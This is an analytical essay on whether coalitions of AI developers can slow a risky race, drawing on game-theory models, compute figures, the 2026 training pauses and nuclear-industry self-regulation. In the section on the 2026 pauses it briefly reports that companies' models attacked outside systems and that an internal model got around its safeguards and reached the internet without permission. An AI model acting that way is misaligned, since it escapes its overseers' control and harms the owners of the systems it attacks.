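This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the company's estimate of its own value, and Anthropic's rivals could say the same of themselves. One way to tell whether it is a reason or an excuse is to ask what would make the company stop. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about someone else building it. If the other two would be enough for him to refuse a pause that China had joined, the main disagreement is over whether AI can be built safely.

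## How large a coalition must be to lower risk

A developer that would not hold back alone might do so if enough others did too. The number needed depends on how much each member would lose by holding back, how close the outsiders are to the leaders, and whether the outsiders speed up in response.

### The smallest group that gains

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling defined k as the smallest number of people who come out ahead by cooperating even though everyone else carries on as before. Suppose, as in the two-firm example, that a developer loses 4 by holding back and makes every developer safer by an amount worth 3. If m developers hold back, each of them gets 3m − 4. A single firm gets −1 and a pair get 2 each, so k is 2, however many others race.

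k rises when each firm's restraint does less good. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, draws on Schelling to argue that in a larger group each member's restraint brings a smaller benefit, while the temptation to break ranks stays the same. If three developers create a danger worth 9 between them, each can remove 3 of it. If ten developers create the same danger, each can remove only 0.9, and k rises to 5. If the least careful developer alone sets the risk, no group short of the whole industry gains.

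A coalition may fall apart even if its members gain from it. In a 1994 paper on environmental treaties, Scott Barrett treated a coalition as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The test assumes that when a member leaves, the others reconsider whether holding back still benefits them.

With ten developers and the original payoffs of 4 and 3, a coalition of two is stable. If one member leaves, the other races too, because holding back alone would give it −1, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. A coalition of three is not stable, because a member that leaves gets 6 from the restraint of the remaining two, compared with 5 for staying. For the same reason, no outsider gains by becoming the third member.

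| Benefit to each developer when one holds back | Size of stable coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each gets if all ten hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2 |

Barrett was similarly pessimistic about treaties, concluding that many countries stay in only when cooperation would achieve little.

Competition for customers can make a large coalition more stable. In the three-firm example where C ships sooner and takes customers from A and B, A and B each get −1 if they hold back without C, so two firms are no longer enough and k is 3. If C left, A and B would therefore do better by racing. C would then get 0, compared with 5 inside the agreement, so it should stay. This works only if A and B can see that C has left and resume racing before C has gained much.

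### Who holds the compute

A limit on the pace of AI development mainly has to cover the developers with enough compute to train a leading model. According to Federal Reserve figures, the United States had 74% of high-end AI compute, China had 14%, and all other countries had 12%. All countries except China together had 86%, so a coalition covering 90% would need the United States, China and at least one other country.

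Counting by company is harder, because developers do not publish full accounts of the compute they use. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones. As a rough calculation, if each of the five strongest American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) has 16 units and each of the five strongest Chinese ones has 1, the total is 85 units. Four American firms hold 75% of it and all five hold 94%, so a coalition with 90% of the compute needs all five. The American firms surely have unequal amounts, but the coalition could reach 90% without the smallest only if that firm had less than about a quarter of the American average.

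| Assumption | Smallest coalition with 90% of the compute |
|---|---|
| American firms have 16 times as much each | 5 American firms |
| American firms have 5 times as much each | 5 American firms and 2 Chinese |
| 16 times as much, and Amazon and Microsoft each match a leading developer | 7 American firms |

The last row matters because a company can have the means to train a leading model without doing so. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the heads of Amazon and Microsoft had said they were comfortable with others leading, though both companies still had teams that seemed to be trying to build frontier models. Both companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, and they might decide to compete harder if those two developers slowed down. About a dozen firms could therefore plausibly train a leading model within a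 year or so, although only about five are at the frontier now.

Rented compute can change these shares quickly. If the five American members each cut their research compute to a quarter of its current level, they would free 60 of their 80 units. An outsider that rented a tenth of the freed compute would go from 1 unit to 7.

The five firms would eventually lose control over today's capabilities even if they kept 94% of the compute and nobody rented any, because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a company with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute could match today's leading model in about two and a half years. At the disputed rate of a 60-fold cut each year, it would take about eight months.

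### How close rivals make the leader careless

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which developers can gain speed by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends the model. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score builds the decisive system first. The winner's s is the chance that the world avoids disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner.

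The losers' payoff in the model depends on enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If e is 0.4, a firm considers a rival's safe win 40% as bad as a disaster and gets a payoff of 0.6 from it.

When firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. The reason is that the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and it then wins a prize worth that much. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is no more than Δ/e. A leader any more careful than that would lose the race.

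Suppose three firms have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and e is 0.8. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the top two formed a coalition and acted as one firm, the nearest rival would be 0.6 behind. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster would fall to 25%. The third firm's absence does little harm because it is too far behind to threaten the leader.

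By this reasoning, a coalition has to include every developer close to the leader. The leading American firms are about two months apart and the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind, so an agreement among the American firms would roughly triple the margin that allows the leader to be cautious. However, American firms may see a Chinese victory as much worse than a win for another American firm. If that doubled e, half of the benefit of the wider margin would disappear.

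More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If firms' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and μ is no more than e, the average chance of disaster with n firms is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 67% with two firms, 83% with five and 91% with ten.

Bova and colleagues add a promise by the winner to give away part of its prize, which makes losing less painful and so lowers the effective enmity. In the three-firm example, suppose each firm pledges half of the prize to causes that it minds funding only a fifth as much as it minds a disaster. The leader's safety then rises from 0.125 to 0.225, still much less than the coalition achieved. Bova and colleagues suggest the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm risks giving up its winnings while its rivals keep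 theirs.

The model's weakness is that each firm chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. This may be why giving firms more information about their positions in the race can raise the risk. Models in which firms can react to one another give a different result.

### When two firms restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above that safe level, and is zero while both firms are below it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate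 α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

If two equally capable firms race, the profits of each grow at the rate α − β. If they pace themselves so that they stay exactly at the safe level, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Pacing is therefore at least as good for both when the danger from racing, expressed as a constant hazard, is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

If racing makes each firm's profits grow by 20% a year and safety improves half as fast as a racing firm does, pacing is better once racing carries a disaster risk of about 10% a year. Firms that care only about profits would accept less risk than that.

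An outcome that is good for both firms may still not happen. Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one in which tied firms pause if they are not too far above the safe level. In the second pattern, if one firm pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader goes only as far as it judges worthwhile and then waits. A firm that breaks a tie therefore gains only a temporary lead, and both firms end up further above the safe level.

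| Danger from racing | What the two firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing only |
| Intermediate | Racing or pacing |
| High | Pacing only |

Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But racing can persist even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Under intermediate conditions, the firms could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Public statements such as the September endorsements therefore have some value, because they can change expectations even though they bind nobody.

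The firms can sustain pacing only if each can see what the other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deployment, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. American developers keep models private for months, so this result supports using embedded evaluators. It also suggests that evaluators should report what the strongest internal model can do, as well as whether it is safe.

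The model includes only two firms. A third firm that always raced would eventually overtake two that held back. From then on, their restraint would not lower the risk at all, because in the model only the most advanced firm creates the danger.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute goes to making models more capable, while safety research gets 5% and customers get whatever remains. The laboratories have an incentive to race because arriving earlier improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

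| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75.0% |
| All three race, but must spend 25% of compute on safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule on research shares binds all three | 4.1% |

Racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months, but under the common rule it takes 69. The safety requirement achieves much less because of the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Raising that share fivefold therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, while the laboratories still race.

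The common rule is far stricter than any developer has proposed. In the model, if x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because compute keeps doubling every six months. To stretch it to 69 months, the laboratories would have to cut the share to about 0.06%. Their compute would have grown almost 2,900-fold by then, so even this share would be a large amount of compute. Compute is unlikely to grow that fast for almost six years, particularly if slower progress discouraged investors from paying for it.

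Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the 75% is not a forecast. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half of their compute on research. The contest explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination in the 75% case, but 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes of racing can be removed. If the chance is below about 11.8%, or if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest can produce the assumed racing speed, however strong it is. The comparison between arrangements is therefore more useful than the percentages.

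Three of the results bear on coalition size. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, as long as the danger from the whole industry does not depend on their number. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. The White House Accord does not slow the race, because its audits do not change how much each laboratory gains from speed.

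In Gan's model, open source slows the race to the pace that coordination would produce, provided that every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one bears the full danger that its research adds. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this, since laboratories publish late, keep some research private and share findings with foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Publishing everything would help people who want to misuse AI, so it could make the pace of development safer but deployment more dangerous. A coalition could avoid some of that trade-off by sharing findings only among its members, but that would restore the advantage over outsiders that makes laboratories race.

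### How much leakage cancels the gain

In the five-developer example, four members cut their risk from 5% to 1%. Leakage would cancel the gain if it raised the outsider's own risk r to the point where

0.99⁴ × (1 − r) = 0.95⁵

which gives r ≈ 19.4%. Smaller coalitions achieve less and are easier to undo.

| Members that cut to 1% | Total risk if outsiders stay at 5% | Risk per outsider that cancels the gain |
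|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | No outsiders |

If one developer holds back alone, the other four need only become slightly more reckless to cancel its effort. If four hold back, the fifth would have to become almost four times as dangerous to cancel theirs. If 18 months of preparation halves a developer's risk, the fifth would have to skip almost three years of preparation, which seems unlikely for a company that is only months behind. Even if its risk doubled to 10%, the total risk would be 13.5%, well below its starting level.

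However, an outsider can become more dangerous without becoming less careful. Customers, staff and investors who leave the coalition's members may help it build more capable systems, and the same safety lapse does more damage with a stronger model. If an outsider moves from third place to first, the risk it poses might therefore rise severalfold.

Restraint can also make outsiders slow down. Followers that learn from the leaders have less to copy when the leaders stop, and in Gan's model rivals partly slow down when one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace. Gan warns that this depends on the size and nature of the prize, so a coalition should not count on it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. We therefore need evidence to tell whether restraint speeds outsiders up or slows them down, and the pauses of 2026 provide a little.

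### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in 2026.

| Disclosed | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run |
| By early September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models |
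| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks |

Both companies' summer pauses followed incidents in which their own models had attacked outside systems. OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code, and said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The August pause was also prompted by early evidence that the coming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's September delay came after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays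 model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

Anthropic's November delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company had also begun waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that safety, security and alignment work are exempt, and that Anthropic kept releasing products, with major releases on 22 September and 9 November. If models that advance the frontier also came 48 days apart, the newest one would be unavailable for capability research a little over a quarter of the time, though researchers could still use the previous model.

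Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic requires of itself. This difference is what one would expect from Schelling's reasoning, because a longer wait puts a firm at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too.

It's hard to say how much Anthropic's six-week delay slows it down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in 12 weeks the year before. Even if it had stopped all progress for those six weeks, and not just pretraining, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far over a full year as it did the year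 before. A company whose compute doubled every six months would also restart with about 17% more compute than it had when it paused.

The other leading American developers showed little sign of joining in. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, when it disclosed its summer pause, was the second leading laboratory to reveal one, so Google, Meta and xAI had announced no training pause by 2 September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's conduct. In July xAI had been preparing its joint model with Cursor. Siegler judged that Google had meanwhile fallen behind again, probably through some mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. None of these is a response to its rivals' pauses.

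*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be difficult. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed pacing the next day, but Meta's did not. Endorsing pacing is much easier than pausing, so these responses are weak evidence of what the three companies would do if the others stopped.

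These cases show that a leading developer can pause part of its training for weeks without obvious commercial ruin. They are much weaker evidence that one company's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same summer, but each was responding to its own accidents and would probably have paused regardless of the other.

They are also weak evidence against leakage. Companies decide on large training runs months before release, so a rival's release in September reflects choices it made before the August pauses. Developers do not publish their training schedules, and outsiders cannot tell from public information whether Meta or xAI brought a run forward, hired more people or bought more compute because OpenAI had slowed.

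The companies may have had other reasons to pause. Siegler mentions cynics who suspect the leading laboratories of trying to shut out competitors, control spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of compute. OpenAI did have a shortage, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A training pause frees chips that can serve customers, so the pause may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it would be at another time.

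Outsiders also cannot be sure how much a company has really paused. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is some protection, but it depends on an employee who knows the schedule and is willing to speak.

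Anthropic's delay is due to last until January, and the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The delay should be a somewhat better test than the summer pauses of whether restraint spreads from one leading developer to another, because no shared scare prompted it. If Google, Meta or xAI delayed one of its own runs during those weeks and cited Anthropic's decision as a reason, that would be the first clear case in 2026.

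## Benefits reserved for members

The pauses of 2026 gave little sign that one developer's restraint leads others to follow, so a coalition that wants more members may have to reward them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a reward that goes only to contributors a selective incentive. The American Medical Association, one of his examples, helped its members fight malpractice suits and sent them a medical journal. Doctors could benefit from the association's lobbying without joining, but had to join to get these services. Also in 1965, James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, groups that share the cost of something they can keep from outsiders, such as a swimming pool.

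### How large the benefit must be

An outsider keeps the safety that members create whether or not it joins, so its decision depends only on what joining would change. It should join if

b > c − g

where b is the club benefit, c is everything it gives up by joining, and g is what it gains from the danger that its own restraint removes. For firm C in the earlier example, c is 4 and g is 3, which gives the threshold of 1. Competition for customers raises c to 10 and the threshold to 7. A developer that sees no danger would set g at zero and need a larger reward.

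A and B could afford to pay C to join. In the version with lost customers, each of them goes from −1 to 5 when C joins, a combined gain of 12, and C needs a benefit worth just over 7. But cash payments cause other problems. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) gives the example of three partners who split a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can do better by agreeing to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then tempt one of those two with a new offer, so no split is stable. Paying one holdout also gives other firms a reason to hold out. A benefit that comes automatically with membership avoids this haggling.

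### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, designed a club to stop countries free-riding on one another's cuts in carbon emissions. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is low and does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

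He applies the formula above to the United States, assuming that the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other high-income countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and spare it an extra $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a tariff it would lose $8.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, since it could then tax imports from the remaining outsiders. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

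Nordhaus ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 regions of the world. Some of the results were:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four tested | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4 |

Figures marked "about" are averages for cases in which membership kept shifting. The club with a $100 target carbon price stays small because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out does not. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target.

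This result probably applies to AI. A benefit that persuades most developers to accept outside testing could persuade almost none to join an agreement on the pace of development, so a coalition might achieve more by asking less of its members.

The tariff that Nordhaus's climate club would impose on non-members is hard to adapt to AI. Only governments can levy one, and Nordhaus thought even they would need to amend trade law to allow it and to forbid retaliation. A group of companies can refuse to deal with a rival, but that risks breaking antitrust law. Club members also gain from imposing the tariff, whereas a cloud company that turns away a careless developer loses a customer. In Nordhaus's model, each extra ton of emissions does about the same damage. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems, and many of the AI risks that worry developers look more like a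 threshold.

### What an AI coalition could offer

The Frontier Model Forum already runs something close to a club. Under an agreement it announced in March 2025, companies share information about flaws in their models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. All six members take part, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole 2026), the Forum director's testimony to Congress. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and used what they learned to improve their protections. The update gives no figures, and the Forum is describing its own work.

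Distillation gave members a commercial reason to share. US authorities estimate that it costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A distiller that one company bans can move to another, so each company's list of suspicious accounts has commercial value to the others. FDD (2026), an American think tank, argues that the companies will need more explicit government oversight to share more. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export control law.

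Safety warnings are a poor benefit to reserve for members, because everyone is at risk when an outsider lacks them. If a Forum member finds a prompt that makes models explain how to grow a pathogen, hiding it from SpaceX leaves one more model exposed. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members, which should reduce risk but also makes membership less valuable. Meserole pointed out that many developers also have their own channels to the US government. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued for treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools. A coalition could similarly separate its information, sending safety warnings to everyone and reserving intelligence about distillers for members.

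Governments control some of the most valuable rewards. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. xAI did not belong to the Forum, so the department evidently did not require membership. It could instead buy only from developers that accept outside audits, and give only those developers classified briefings about attempts to steal model weights. These briefings should appeal to leading developers, since Anthropic says the highest level of security is difficult to reach without the national security community. The White House Accord attaches no reward to its duties.

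Many outsiders want compute more than any other benefit, but it is also the riskiest to share, because chips that run safety tests can also train stronger models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared compute for safety work among the ways laboratories could cooperate. Felstead expects it to help smaller laboratories and to stop safety work from losing out when resources are short. Lenders could keep the chips in their own data centres and allow only agreed uses. The borrower might still move its own chips from safety work to training, so the loan would have to be used for tests that the borrower would not otherwise have run.

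### Legal protection and insurance

A law could reward audited companies by making them harder to sue. California considered this in SB 813. In an early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have appointed private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

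The legislature dropped that presumption before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A careful developer can therefore show a jury its audit, which helps its case, but much less than a presumption in its favour would.

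California also enacted AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The official summary mentions no legal protection for audited companies. The two laws create a system that could later support a club benefit, but they do not yet provide much of one.

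Some supporters of regulation oppose offering liability protection as a benefit. Amodei argues that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and Mowshowitz quotes this and strongly agrees. If an audit protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to fix anything its auditor missed. The early version of SB 813 reduced this problem by letting plaintiffs rebut the presumption, though that also made the protection less certain.

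Insurers could offer a milder version of the same reward by charging audited developers less. To set the discount, an insurer would need to know how much audits reduce losses, and frontier AI has too short a record to show that. Insurance also suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer could pay.

### The race to the top

A developer can also gain from good conduct without a coalition to reward it, which is the idea behind the race to the top. In November, Amodei wrote that the race's effects are "in fact very strong" and that people underestimate them because they happen implicitly. He is describing his experience as an employer, but he does not name the practices that rivals copied or say how many recruits they lost.

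The clearest recent case is Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators, which OpenAI then matched. It supports the claim that companies copy one another, but not that they do it to compete for recruits. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, before OpenAI could have lost any staff over it. The copying may also fall short of the promise. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

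Mowshowitz also doubts what recruits tell the companies they turned down. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice to make a good impression, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. But if rivals do overestimate the practice, one that adopts it and sees no improvement in its hiring has little reason to keep it.

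Mowshowitz's larger objection is still that Anthropic speeds up the race on capabilities. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic does not need first place. Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, which is unknown.

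High pay can outweigh a good reputation in recruiting. Felstead mentions a report that Meta lured Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. The recruiting advantage of a practice also shrinks as the practice spreads, because recruits cannot choose between companies based on something they all do. A company could still be reluctant to drop the practice, since it would then stand out.

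### Which outsiders each benefit could move

Outsiders want different things, so one package is unlikely to attract them all. The entries below are judgements about how strongly each benefit would appeal to them.

| Benefit | Open-weight developer | Chinese laboratory | American holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about distillers | Weak: others can already copy its models freely | Weak: members suspect some Chinese firms of distilling | Strong |
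| Government contracts and classified briefings | Moderate if American | None | Strong |
| Compute | Strong for small firms | Strong, but it would shrink the American lead | Weak if it owns large data centres |
| Legal protection | Weak: users can alter the model that auditors examined | Moderate for products sold in the United States | Moderate |
| Recruits | Moderate | Weak: it mostly hires in another market | Moderate |
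| Access to cloud marketplaces | Moderate | Moderate | Weak if it has its own customers |

Access to cloud marketplaces is the benefit in the table most like Nordhaus's tariff. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon belongs to the Forum. If the big cloud companies listed only models that had passed an independent safety test, a Chinese or open-weight developer would have a commercial reason to take the test. The pressure would be limited, because customers could still download the weights and run them elsewhere. A foreign laboratory might suspect the test was a trade barrier, so an institute that sold no models would have to run it.

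American holdouts look easiest to attract, because the Forum and the US government can offer them things they want. Chinese laboratories would value chips most. Without chips, the smaller rewards might persuade them to accept testing, but probably not a limit on pace.

### Members in name only

A valuable benefit also attracts developers that want the reward without the restraint. Suppose the benefit in the three-firm example is worth 2. C gets 6 outside the agreement and 7 as an honest member. If it joins and secretly keeps racing, it gets 8. Should the club catch it with probability q and withdraw the whole benefit, cheating yields 6 + 2(1 − q) on average, which is less than 7 only if q is above one half. In general, the club has to catch cheats with a probability of more than

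(c − g)/b

A benefit worth 4 would lower the required probability to a quarter. A larger benefit therefore makes honesty easier to enforce, but only if the club withdraws it from members who cheat. If the club doesn't check members' conduct, a larger benefit just gives cheats more.

Weak entry standards have the same effect as weak detection, a problem that also troubled the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. Mowshowitz does not know how anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He says Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California law that is separate from the one it actually uses. If a club accepted such documents as proof of good conduct, a company could qualify with careful writing.

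The same problem can affect auditors. Under SB 813, they may take payment from the companies they assess, though the fee cannot depend on the result. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit, so an auditor could go to work for a developer soon after assessing it.

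## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Long before AI, some companies joined industry programmes for the benefits without accepting the restraints. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up a programme to raise safety standards after a disaster damaged their whole industry's reputation. The nuclear programme inspects its members and can penalise careless ones. The chemical programme did neither for its first decade, and its members cut their pollution no faster than non-members.

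### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Only one company had the accident, but public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes how appalling safety practices were before the accident and how much INPO changed them. The title refers to the risk that another accident at any plant could ruin all the operators.

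INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other utilities, visits a plant, watches people work and reports weaknesses to the company. Between visits, INPO monitors operating data from every plant. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

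INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shows the grades to its members' chief executives at a private annual meeting. It does not publish them, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank with inspectors. An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face peers who understand the grade and whose own companies the plant puts at risk.

Insurers add financial pressure to meet INPO's standards. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, listed in INPO's *Our Partners*, covers damage to plants and the cost of interruptions in supply. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is effectively compulsory.

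The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also makes every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant once private insurance runs out. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, argues that this gave operators a strong reason to monitor one another. Suppose 50 operators share a $500 million bill, and each pays $10 million. Inspections that cut the industry's yearly chance of such an accident from 4% to 2% would save each operator $200,000 a year on average, so each should be willing to pay up to that much for them. But sharing the bill also gives each operator less reason to be careful than if it paid for everything, because an operator that causes an accident loses its own reactor but pays only a fiftieth of the shared bill.

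The NRC can fine an operator or shut its plant, and it has left some of its own work, particularly on training programmes, to INPO. According to INPO, every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member without a break. INPO now has 22 members.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's private pressure does not always work. In December 1985 its evaluators concluded that performance at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, was still declining. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, describes a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the utility's chairman the next month. Pate called standards at the plant "unacceptably low" and warned that the pattern would not change unless the chairman acted. INPO had identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance.

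Fourteen months later the plant was still badly run. In March 1987 the NRC received information that control-room operators had at times left the room unattended or slept on duty. After checking the reports, it ordered Philadelphia Electric Company on 31 March to suspend operation of both reactors (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

Even then, in the view of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the company's first response did not acknowledge how deep the problems went. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote again and called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues, and resigned five days later. In April, after what the NRC described as considerable prodding by itself and other outside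 organisations, the company sent it a comprehensive plan that included a management reorganisation. In August the NRC fined the plant's owners $1.25 million, its largest fine up to that time (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988), though the lost output of two reactors must have cost them far more.

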